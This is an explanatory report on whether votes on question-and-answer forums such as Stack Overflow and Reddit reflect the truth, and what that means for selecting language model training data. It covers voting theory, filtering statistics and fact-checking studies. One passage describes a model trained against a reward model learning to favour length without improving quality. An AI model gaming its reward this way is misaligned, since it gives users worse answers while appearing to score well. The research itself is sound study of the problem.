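# Do Upvotes Track Truth? Evidence from Question-and-Answer Forums and What It Means for Language Model Training Data

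## How forum votes work and how they enter training data

On community question-answering sites, users ask and answer questions, and readers rate the answers. The best-known example is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that opened in 2008. Its parent company, also called Stack Overflow, runs the wider Stack Exchange network, which has sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. Yahoo! Answers took questions on any subject from 2005 until Yahoo closed it in 2021. Reddit is primarily a discussion site, but many of its topic forums, called subreddits, consist mainly of questions and replies.

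Besides the text of posts, these sites record which ones readers approved of. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used this record for years to choose training text. It covers tens of millions of posts and costs far less than paying experts to check them. The practice rests on the assumption that posts readers approve of are usually good, which includes being true. If readers also approve of answers because they sound confident or appear near the top of the page, a developer who selects by votes may collect persuasive errors along with the facts.

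### Votes, acceptance and reputation

Readers of a Stack Exchange site can vote an answer up or down. The site displays the answer's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, beside the text. An answer with 12 upvotes and 10 downvotes therefore shows the same score as one with 2 upvotes and no downvotes, although readers disagreed about the first. Only users with at least 1,000 reputation points can see the two counts separately.

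Only the person who asked the question can accept an answer, and they can accept just one, marking it as having solved the problem. Answers appear in order of score by default, but until 2021 Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer above the others whatever its score. For most of the site's history, the asker's choice therefore determined which answer later visitors saw first.

Until late 2025, Stack Overflow users needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down (Stack Overflow, 2025). This made approval much easier to express than disapproval. A newcomer who followed a bad answer and saw it fail usually could not vote it down. The company then opened voting to all users through what it calls "free votes", partly to bring new users back. Nearly all the votes now in the archive date from before that change.

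According to Stack Overflow's *Reputation and voting*, a help page for the workplace edition of the software, an author gains 10 reputation points for each upvote on an answer and 15 when the asker accepts it, and loses 2 for each downvote. Votes can add at most 200 points a day, but acceptance marks and bounties (rewards that users give from their own points) do not count towards the limit. Because an upvote adds more than a downvote subtracts, an author can gain reputation from an answer with a negative score. An answer with three upvotes and five downvotes has a score of −2, but its author gains 30 points and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. A high reputation therefore shows that someone has written a lot that some people liked, which is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

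Reputation also gives users power over other people's posts. On an established Stack Exchange site, a user with 2,000 points can edit them without review, one with 3,000 can vote to close questions, and one with 20,000 can vote to delete answers with negative scores. The content that remains in the archive therefore depends partly on users who gained these privileges through earlier votes.

Reddit has looser rules. Any account can vote, and the site has no general counterpart to the accepted answer. High-scoring comments appear first by default, though *What Is Reddit?* notes that readers can choose to see the newest first, or the "controversial" ones with many votes in both directions. Posts, which often link to another website, are ranked by age as well as score, so a post from half an hour ago with a score of 8 appears above one from an hour ago with the same score. Reddit also keeps a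 running total for each user, called karma. Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained* cites the site's help text, which says that karma only approximates a user's upvotes, and adds that awards from other users now count toward it.

*A Survey of Community Question Answering* (Patra, 2017), whose examples include Yahoo! Answers, describes a "best answer" as one that the asker picked or that received the most upvotes. On some sites, then, the label could reflect either one person's judgment or many people's votes.

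### Relevant, correct, credible, popular

An answer is relevant if it addresses the question. It is correct if what it says is true, or its code works, by a standard outside the forum. It is credible if readers find it believable, and popular if many of them approve of it. Answers often have several of these properties at once, which is why people treat them as the same. For example, *Stack Overflow*, a methodological page from OECD.AI, the artificial intelligence observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranks the quality of answers by their score. It also treats acceptance as the asker's choice of the most relevant answer, and neither definition includes correctness.

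An answer can easily have one of these properties without another. Patra gives the example of a meme or sarcastic one-liner that gets many upvotes without answering anything, so it is popular but not relevant. Jokes are a nuisance for model builders, but readers can usually spot them more easily than errors that look like helpful answers.

In an invented example, a programmer asks how to delete every zero from a list of numbers in Python. The top answer reads, "Just loop over the list and call remove() on each zero. I've used this in production for ten years and it has never failed." The asker tries it on the list 3, 0, 5, 0, gets 3, 5, and accepts the answer, which eventually reaches a score of 46. The answer is wrong, even though it is relevant, popular, and credible because it is short, definite and backed by experience. When Python deletes an item during a loop, the later items move up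 one place and the loop skips the next one, so the list 3, 0, 0, 5 becomes 3, 0, 5.

Nobody in this example was unusually careless. The asker even ran a test, and it passed. Suppose that two days later someone else recommends building a new list from the nonzero numbers, which always works, and that this reply ends up with a score of 3. The wrong answer still has the higher score, is marked as accepted, and earned its author more reputation.

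### Three routes from a vote to a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building one. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

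−log p(next word | preceding words)

over the whole collection. Truth has no place in this sum. A false sentence in the collection becomes more probable through training just as a true one does. A developer who wants an accurate model therefore has good reason to care which pages go in, but no staff could read them all, and votes offer a way of sorting text without reading it.

The simplest way to use votes to select training data is to follow links. Reddit users post links to outside pages and vote on the posts. A developer can collect every link whose post reached a minimum score, download the linked pages, and train on them, as OpenAI did for its 2019 language model, GPT-2. Some voters will have read the page and others only the headline, but the developer includes the whole article, however long, based on the post's score.

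Quality filters use votes indirectly. They usually contain a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into classes. The developer supplies a reference set of texts that count as high quality, for instance upvoted forum answers, and a second set of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns which words and phrases are more common in the reference set. It then scores every page between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles that set, and the developer keeps the pages above a cut-off. Most of those pages were never voted on and are kept because they resemble text that was. If the Python answer about remove() were in the reference set, pages in the same brisk, first-person style would score higher, whatever their topic.

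Votes can also enter after pretraining, through a reward model. This is a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers often pay people to compare answers, but a forum supplies comparisons for nothing: take two answers to the same question, and treat the one with the higher score as preferred. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and a standard method of training fits these numbers so that

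P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A is rated 2 points above B, the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that people prefer A. Training raises r for the preferred answer in each pair and lowers it for the other. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the distortion caused by popular topics attracting more votes than obscure ones. But earlier answers still have more time to collect votes, and unless the developer sets a minimum vote gap or weights the pairs, a 41-to-40 result counts as much in training as a 400-to-3 result. In the Python case, the faulty answer would win by a wide margin, 46 to 3, and the reward model would learn to rate it higher.

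Vote data has been easy to get because Stack Overflow has long published a dump of its public data under a Creative Commons licence. The copy in Brent Ozar's *Updated, Larger Stack Overflow Demo Database* holds 59.8 million posts and 239 million vote records, or about four per post, so many scores come from only a few voters.

### The sites and their data agreements in 2025 and 2026

Stack Overflow now receives few new questions, so its archive consists almost entirely of older posts. In *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, Cornelißen (2026) used the site's public query tool to count the questions asked each month. Users asked 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The count fell to 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. These counts leave out deleted questions, and older months have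 had more time to lose some, so the true fall is probably steeper. The decline began well before ChatGPT, and many users blame the site's habit of closing questions. In an interview, *AI Changed Stack Overflow for the Better* (MLOps Community, 2025), chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar said that moderation used to close half of all questions, and defended this as the way to build a library without duplicates.

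The mix of people is also changing. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reported that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. In Stack Overflow's own survey of more than 30,000 people, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the source of an AI answer. Model builders face a problem because recent software gets few new answers and votes, while old answers keep the scores they earned when they were current. Reddit has fared better, reporting more than 100 million daily users at the end of 2024.

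Stack Overflow used to close questions that had no single right answer. On 19 February 2026, it extended an experiment with opinion-based questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). A vote on a reply to such a question can express agreement or interest, but there may be no fact that would make the reply right or wrong.

Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT answers over concerns about unreliable content, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow signs deal with OpenAI to strengthen models on its data* (2024). Yet in 2026 the company launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share knowledge and verify solutions, according to a company statement of 29 October reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Reddit leaves rules on AI-written posts largely to the volunteers who moderate each subreddit. Where such posts get through, votes no longer distinguish human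 writing from a model's.

Access to forum data has moved from free to paid. *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data* reports that Reddit barred anyone from training models on its content without permission, and that Chandrasekar said training on Stack Overflow posts without crediting their writers broke the site's terms. On 6 May 2024 Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its data service to improve its models and would credit the site within ChatGPT. Reddit formed a partnership with OpenAI ten days later, according to *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit’s largest investors* (Counts and Ghaffary, 2024). It had already made an agreement with Google that February. In August 2025 Chandrasekar told MLOps Community that "all the AI providers" officially licensed Stack Overflow's data, and named OpenAI and Google.

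The Stack Overflow contracts are subscriptions with an unusual penalty. The company's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) says that partners who lose access must retrain their models without the data. Contributors have less leverage. When some tried to delete their posts to protest the OpenAI agreement, the company suspended their accounts, because its terms irrevocably license every contribution to it. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported that Chandrasekar put their number in the "low hundreds".

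Stack Overflow sells votes along with its posts. An older page for its data service advertised more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators". In June 2025 the company put posts and votes from Stack Overflow and about 150 Stack Exchange sites on the marketplace of Snowflake, a data-storage firm. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that this agreement is mainly for retrieval, in which a finished model looks up posts while answering and does not train on them. *Stack Exchange knowledge is for everyone (and now available on Snowflake Marketplace)* (Stack Overflow, 2025) describes the material as "written and validated by subject matter experts" and its metadata as "quality signals". That description is generous, because for most of the site's history anyone with 15 points could upvote, and the accepted answer was chosen by the asker alone, who had not known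 the answer.

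## Theory: when votes should point to the truth

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that voters who are not experts can still find the right answer together if each is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. His jury theorem remains the main theoretical reason to trust a vote count, but forum votes often break both conditions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

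Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's result assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that voters are independent, so one voter being right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

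With 11 voters, a majority means at least six, so the probability that the majority is correct is

P = Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 11. If p is 0.6, the sum comes to about 0.75. With 101 such voters it is about 0.98. But if p is 0.4, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. More votes make a crowd more reliable when its members lean towards the truth, and more reliably wrong when they lean away from it.

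On a forum, the two options in Condorcet's jury theorem might be "this answer works" and "it does not". Even when the theorem's premises hold, many posts attract too few voters for the majority to be much more accurate than a single voter. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time.

A voter's chance of being right falls below one half when the evidence that most people have points the wrong way. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Crowds that know the subject can make the same kind of mistake. When Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to price twentieth-century works, the average professional had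 a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 piece was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel recognised it only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most art sells for low prices, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person.

Programming questions can mislead in the same way. The faulty Python answer from the earlier example will pass most readers' quick tests, as it passed the asker's. Advice that was right for an old version of a program may still match what most readers remember.

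Some questions on a site will mislead its voters. Suppose that p, the chance that a voter is right, is 0.6 on 80% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. A single voter is then right 56% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 65%. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches 80% but can't exceed it, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result, in which a crowd of any size can do no better than the evidence its members share.

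Independence is also hard to achieve, because voters can share a source of error without influencing each other. Two programmers who have never met may have learned the same mistake from the same tutorial, and secret ballots would not fix this. On a forum, voters influence each other too, because they can see the score.

### How sensible voters can follow each other into error

Economists have studied what happens when people decide one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons behind them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an introductory example in which 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Beforehand, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person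 infers that hint, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and goes to A too. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing new from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although their combined hints make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice, given what others did, no longer depends on their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through a simple version person by person, and the same reasoning applies easily to votes on an answer. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each reader privately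 runs a test that gives the correct result with probability p.

1. Ann votes first. She has only her own test, so she votes up if it succeeds and down if it fails. Either way, her vote reveals her result.
2. Bob sees an upvote from Ann. If his test also succeeds, he votes up. If it fails, the two results cancel out, and by assumption he then follows his own and votes down. His vote therefore reveals his result too.
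3. Carol sees two upvotes. Even if her own test fails, the evidence is two to one in favour, so she votes up. Her vote no longer depends on her test.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have voted up in any case. He has the same two useful votes to go on as she did, so he also votes up, and so does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol would have been back in Ann's position, and the process would have started again. A cascade forms as soon as one of these successive pairs agrees. Both are right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², so the cascade is correct with probability

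p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.6 this is about 69%, or about 63% in the 1992 version, where undecided people toss a coin. For 101 people who voted independently, it is about 98%. Each person in the model makes the best use of what they can see, but the later votes add nothing to what the group knows. In an extreme case, an answer with a score of 46 would reflect the evidence of only two people.

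Unlike people in this model, readers of real forums can skip voting and can leave comments, and both differences could help. A comment such as "this misses the second of two adjacent zeros" gives later readers evidence, and the 2021 survey finds that groups who can see one another's evidence eventually reach the right choice. Groups can also reach it if some members may have evidence of any strength, so that a person who is nearly certain will go against the crowd. In the model, however, everyone sees the choices in order and can tell that a person who goes against the crowd must know something. Most forum readers see only a total, so when a well-informed downvote lowers it from 46 to 45, they can't tell that the voter knew something.

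Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that because so little evidence supports a cascade, a small amount of new public information can change what everyone does next. This is more reassuring for a forum's readers than for someone who collects its scores, because a correction may stop new upvotes, but the old ones remain unless voters come back to change them.

### Lift: what a filter does to the share of correct answers

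A model builder does not need votes to be right every time. It may be enough that correct answers pass a vote filter more often than wrong ones. The lift of a signal measures this difference:

lift = P(signal | correct) / P(signal | wrong).

Statisticians call the lift a likelihood ratio. If 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones reach a score of 5, that score has a lift of 3. A lift of 1 means that the signal gives no information about correctness, and a lift below 1 means that wrong answers are more likely than correct ones to show it.

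To see how lift changes a collection, take N answers, of which a share q are correct. Let a be the chance that a correct answer passes the filter and b the chance that a wrong one does. The filter keeps Nqa correct answers and N(1 − q)b wrong ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of correctness after filtering:

odds after = [q / (1 − q)] × (a / b) = odds before × lift.

The effect of filtering therefore depends on how accurate the collection was to begin with. A lift of 3 raises a collection that is 50% correct to 75%, but raises one that is 90% correct to only about 96%. A builder needs to know the original error rate as well as the lift to predict how accurate the filtered text will be.

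Lift also doesn't show which errors get through. In an invented collection of 2,000 answers, 70% are correct. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones sound confident, and the rest sound tentative, so before voting, tone is unrelated to correctness. Voters favour both correct answers and confident ones.

| Kind of answer | Before | Chance of passing | After | Share before | Share after |
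|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, confident | 700 | 40% | 280 | 35% | 57% |
| Correct, hedged | 700 | 15% | 105 | 35% | 21% |
| Wrong, confident | 300 | 30% | 90 | 15% | 18% |
| Wrong, hedged | 300 | 5% | 15 | 15% | 3% |

The filter keeps 490 answers, and 385 of them are correct, so accuracy rises from 70% to about 79%. The lift formula gives the same result. Correct answers pass 27.5% of the time and wrong ones 17.5%, so the lift is about 1.57. Multiplying the original odds of 7 to 3 by 1.57 gives about 3.67 to 1, or about 79%.

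Of the 105 errors that remain, 90 sound confident, which is about 86%, up from 50%. Errors in general have become rarer, but confident errors have grown from 15% to 18% of the whole collection, because a confident wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing and the average answer has a 24.5% chance. Any group of answers that passes more often than average will grow as a share of the text, whether or not the answers are true.

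A filter can therefore select for both accuracy and confident error, and someone who checks only the share of correct answers will miss the second effect. The filter also changes what tone indicates about accuracy. Among the answers that passed, 87.5% of the hedged ones are correct but only about 76% of the confident ones, because few incorrect hedged answers passed. A model's training text would still contain three confident answers for every hedged one.

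### Why filtering harder can stop helping

Suppose a second round of filtering gives each of the four groups the same chance of passing as the first did. Accuracy then rises from 79% to only about 82%, not the 85% that multiplying the odds by 1.57 again would give, and 97% of the remaining errors sound confident. The wrong answers that survived the first round were mostly the kind that voters like, so they pass the second at a higher rate than wrong answers passed the first. For the same reason, a builder who requires both a high score and an acceptance mark cannot multiply the two lifts unless the signals are independent among correct answers and also among wrong ones.

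This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, cite the popular version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that people can no longer rely on a measure once they start aiming for it. They write the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ.

On a forum, M could be an answer's score, G its accuracy, and ξ everything else that attracts votes, such as humour or a good position on the page. An answer can have a very high M because G is high, ξ is high, or both. How accurate the top-ranked answers are depends on whether G or ξ more often takes extreme values.

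El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the discrepancy ξ is unrelated to the goal G. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the measure loses its connection to the goal very slowly as selection tightens. If G has an upper limit and ξ follows an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common, the goal improves at first and then levels off. If ξ has a thicker tail than G, so that huge values occasionally occur, the measure and the goal can move in opposite directions among the top candidates. For thick-tailed cases, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, choosing fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive, and with 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%. The less favourable cases deserve attention here because accuracy has an upper limit, while a few posts attract enormous numbers of votes.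 The percentages come from a simplified model and should not serve as cut-offs for forum scores.

In practice ξ may well depend on G. A writer who ignores the exceptions can give a simpler and more appealing answer than one who mentions them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow for such dependence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In their bell-curve case, the goal keeps rising as selection tightens, provided it varies more than the discrepancy does, even though its correlation with the measure falls towards zero. They call this benign. In another of their cases, the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, and tighter selection drives the goal to its minimum. A builder cannot determine from theory alone which case a forum resembles.

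Selection can also fail when a trait correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a language model trained against it may then write longer answers that are no better. Confidence could work the same way if experts usually write more firmly than beginners, because a model can copy the firm tone without the expertise.

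Experiments with web text show a similar rise and fall. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested a classifier whose reference set consisted of pages linked from Reddit. Gao used it to discard between 41% and 93% of the documents in samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained a model on the same amount of remaining text each time. Average performance on 13 tests first improved and then declined. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, and found that text resembling books stayed about as common until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then became much rarer. The classifier had apparently begun to remove good text that did not look like its reference set. Few of the tests measured truthfulness, so the decline shows a loss of general ability more than a rise in false statements.

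More recent results cast doubt on whether large models need such filters at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) did best on the unfiltered sample if they were trained long enough. These larger models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order. The comparison mainly measured how well models predicted other text, which is not a test of truth. Mohri and colleagues also say that false content that looks just like high-quality text could still do harm, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. A confident wrong answer with many upvotes fits that description well, and a model cannot learn to discount it as easily as a page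 of scrambled words.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Counting votes more carefully does not help when the majority is wrong. For such cases, Prelec and colleagues propose asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. Their method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In the Philadelphia case, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, since they knew both the capital and the common mistake. The average prediction for yes was therefore very high, and the actual share of yes votes fell short of it, which made "no", the correct answer, the surprisingly popular one.

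The method would work as follows on the Python example, with invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of readers think the loop is safe and expect 85% of readers to agree. The other 40% know that it skips items, but expect 70% of readers to think it safe. The average prediction is

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%.

Only 60% actually call the loop safe, so "unsafe" wins with 40% of the vote, because readers expected it to get just 21%.

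The simpler method of giving more weight to confident voters did not correct the Philadelphia result, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also show that no method that uses only votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even with perfectly rational voters. They construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. The questions differ in how people expect others to vote.

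They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the method little information to use. In a later study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, the method beat majority voting, media experts and a statistical rating system at forecasting American football results, though the researchers called their findings exploratory.

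In theory, the method picks the answer that best fits the evidence people hold, and that answer will be wrong if all of the evidence misleads. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) object that the method works only when information is spread among people in a narrow range of ways. They offer another procedure that also uses beliefs about other people's beliefs.

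Neither procedure can correct the votes in an existing forum archive, because the sites never asked voters what they expected others to think. A site could start asking, but it would have to hide the score until voters had answered, because otherwise they could simply copy their predictions from it.

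## Answers checked by people: how many are wrong and what marks the true ones

The lift formula starts from the share of answers that are wrong, which forums don't record. Researchers have estimated it by sampling answers and either looking up the facts or asking experts to judge them. They put the share of bad answers anywhere from about 6% to about half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as bad and which answers it chose to check.

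### True and false answers on Qatar Living

On Qatar Living, a forum about life in that country, a user asked whether it was true that nobody could extend a visit visa beyond six months. One person replied that the maximum was nine months. Two others said six, and one of them added that users had answered this many times before. The organisers of SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing software, labelled all three replies "good" because they addressed the question. The government's website gave the limit as six months, so the "good" reply that said nine was false.

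Mihaylova, Nakov and colleagues (2018), in *Fact Checking in Community Forums*, measured how often forum answers are wrong. They started from Qatar Living threads that SemEval had labelled, and kept only questions with a factual answer, such as a request for a phone company's customer service number. They dropped small talk, requests for opinions and questions with several parts. This left 71 questions with 249 answers labelled good. Four annotators separately checked each answer against trusted outside sources, then discussed every one until they agreed on a label. The team had considered paying online workers instead, but a trial suggested that many would not gather the necessary evidence.

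| Label | Answers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 128 | 51% |
| Partly true (the annotators could confirm only part of it) | 38 | 15% |
| The writer expressed uncertainty | 26 | 10% |
| False | 22 | 9% |
| Not factual, such as an opinion | 19 | 8% |
| True only under conditions that the answer left out | 16 | 6% |

One of the false answers told a dog owner that pit bulls could enter Qatar, which bans the breed. The other labels cover milder problems. Someone looking for table tennis was told that players met at a bowling centre on Thursdays and Fridays. The annotators could confirm that the centre had tables but not which days people played, so they labelled the answer partly true, though it may have been entirely true.

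These counts give different error rates depending on which answers are included. Plainly false answers make up 9% of the sample, or 15% of the answers that were either plainly true or plainly false. Answers that were anything other than plainly true make up 49% of the sample. Mihaylova and colleagues used this widest group as their negative class, which makes sense for a tool that warns readers to double-check an answer, but the 49% figure does not mean that half the answers on the forum were false.

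The annotators also judged answers by the facts as of summer 2017, so an answer that was right when posted could count as false. This is harsh on the writer but reasonable for training text, since people will use the model years later. The annotators left out answers they could not confirm as true or false, and answers that go out of date within days. The sample included all relevant answers regardless of what readers thought of them, so it can't show whether votes would have picked out the true ones.

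### Which clues helped to identify true answers

Mihaylova and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate the 128 true answers from the other 121, using one group of clues at a time. They held back all the answers to one question, trained the classifier on the answers to the other 70, tested it on the held-back answers, and repeated this for every question. A classifier that labeled every answer true would be right 51.4% of the time.

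The paper reports the accuracy figures below. The counts and lift are calculated from its precision (the share of passed answers that were true) and recall (the share of true answers that passed). Lift here compares true answers with all others, including uncertain and unconfirmed ones.

| Clue | Accuracy | True answers passed (of 128) | Others passed (of 121) | Lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar text elsewhere on the forum | 65.5% | 85 | 43 | 1.87 |
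| Support from other websites | 63.5% | 115 | 78 | 1.39 |
| Wording of the answer | 60.6% | 87 | 57 | 1.44 |
| Articles by 38 trusted users | 60.2% | 77 | 48 | 1.52 |
| Similar answers in the same thread | 53.4% | 91 | 79 | 1.09 |
| Author's activity | 42.6% | 105 | 120 | 0.83 |

The best sign that an answer was true was agreement with the rest of the forum. The program turned each question and answer into a search query, ran it over all of Qatar Living, and measured how closely the results resembled the answer. In the visa case, "six months" comes up in many threads. This works a little like Condorcet's vote, with people who answered on different occasions as the voters, and it has the same weakness when many of them learned the same mistake. Agreement within a single thread helped much less, because a thread has few answers to compare and a program that measures similar wording will score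 "9 months maximum" as very close to "6 months maximum".

Web searches kept 90% of the true answers, but also 64% of the others. They were more accurate than the forum's trusted articles but had a lower lift, because accuracy also rises when more of the true answers are kept. A model builder with far more text than they can use would care more about lift, while one with little text might prefer the web search.

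The program that counted words signaling certainty, doubt, opinion or feeling, such as "know", "think" and "possibly", did better than chance. This does not by itself show that confident answers are more often true, because the annotators had put all 26 answers whose writers sounded unsure, including one ending "That's what I heard", into the negative class whatever the facts were. That labeling gave an advantage to any program that looked at wording. Filtering with this classifier would remove honestly expressed doubt along with error.

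A classifier based on author activity did worse than always guessing "true", probably because of how the test worked rather than because active users were less reliable. It labeled 225 of the 249 answers "true" and 24 "not true", but 23 of those 24 were true. True answers outnumbered the rest by only seven, so leaving a question with many true answers out of the training data could make "not true" the more common label there. A classifier with no useful information would then guess "not true" for the omitted answers, most of which were true.

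Another set of author features, which estimated how often a user's past answers had addressed the question, reached only 28.9%. Mihaylova and colleagues point out that none of these profiles recorded whether a user's earlier answers were true. The profiles also didn't include reputation points like Stack Overflow's, so the result is weak evidence about those.

With 249 answers, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and probably more because answers to the same question are related. The forum search classified five more answers correctly than the web search. Even a combination of clues chosen for its accuracy classified only 72.3% of answers correctly.

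### A competition with the same forum

The team later added more answers and ran the problem as an open competition, *SemEval-2019 Task 8* (Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues, 2019). Entrants had to sort answers to factual questions into true, false and non-factual. The false class included answers that were partly true, conditional or uncertain, and the non-factual class included every answer that did not address the question. Three annotators labelled each answer and settled disagreements by discussion.

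The organisers reported that none of the eleven teams that entered beat a program that always chose the most common label, which was 83.0% accurate. The best entry reached 81.5%. It used BERT, a language model from Google, along with the name of the user who had replied.

However, the paper's table of labels doesn't match the 83.0%. It lists 231 of the 310 test answers as non-factual, so always choosing that label would be right 74.5% of the time, and the top two entries did better than that. The two percentages can't both describe the same set of answers, so it is unclear whether the programs failed.

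Overall accuracy was a poor measure of fact-checking here because a program could score well just by spotting replies that gave no usable fact. By the published counts, only 79 test answers were in the true or false classes. A fairer measure takes the share of each class that a program identified correctly and averages the three shares. The second-placed team, from Columbia University, scored 63.5% on this measure, while always choosing one label would score 33.3%, so its program had learned something about the rarer classes.

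The share of true answers also differed a lot between batches from the same forum. Of the answers labelled true or false, 55% were true in the training data and 43% in the test data. The organisers released each batch as they finished it and did not try to balance the batches. A dataset builder who checked only one batch of this size could easily misjudge the forum's share of true answers by ten percentage points.

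### Health advice

Most expert checks of forum answers concern health, where errors can hurt people and reference works exist to check against. In *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (2018), Farrell, a health sciences librarian, examined every answered question from six months on two American parenting sites, BabyCenter and WhattoExpect. She compared the advice on diagnosis and treatment with four reference works that doctors and pharmacists use. The references at least partly supported 54.1% of the advice on BabyCenter and at least partly refuted 16.2%. On WhattoExpect, they at least partly supported 47.2% and at least partly refuted 6.3%.

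For about a quarter of the advice, Farrell found no evidence either way, often because it recommended natural remedies that few people had studied. Of the advice that her references either supported or refuted, they refuted about 23% on BabyCenter and 12% on WhattoExpect. Farrell concluded that the forums were not a major source of misinformation, and mentioned an earlier study of a diabetes forum for retired people in which 9% of advice was inaccurate or potentially misleading. But she worked alone, without a doctor to help with difficult cases, and she left out advice on prevention, including vaccination.

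In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016), eight doctors and nine people without medical training assessed threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. The researchers had picked the 25 threads by hand from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The assessors rated the information somewhat or very inaccurate in 11 of their 79 assessments and seriously incomplete in 18. In only three did they think a reader might endanger their health. Many of the low ratings were for chickenpox threads in which people argued about vaccines and herbal remedies.

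The assessors often disagreed about the worst threads. In one Reddit thread, a parent had posted a photo of a child's spots. One doctor scored the thread 23 on a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst), and another scored it 13. Some replies had told the parent to see a doctor, and the parent later reported doing so.

Cole and colleagues argue that good replies in a thread can dilute bad ones. This helps people who read the whole thread, but a developer who extracts single answers as training text removes the corrections around them. A thread that assessors found safe as a whole may still contain an answer that is dangerous on its own.

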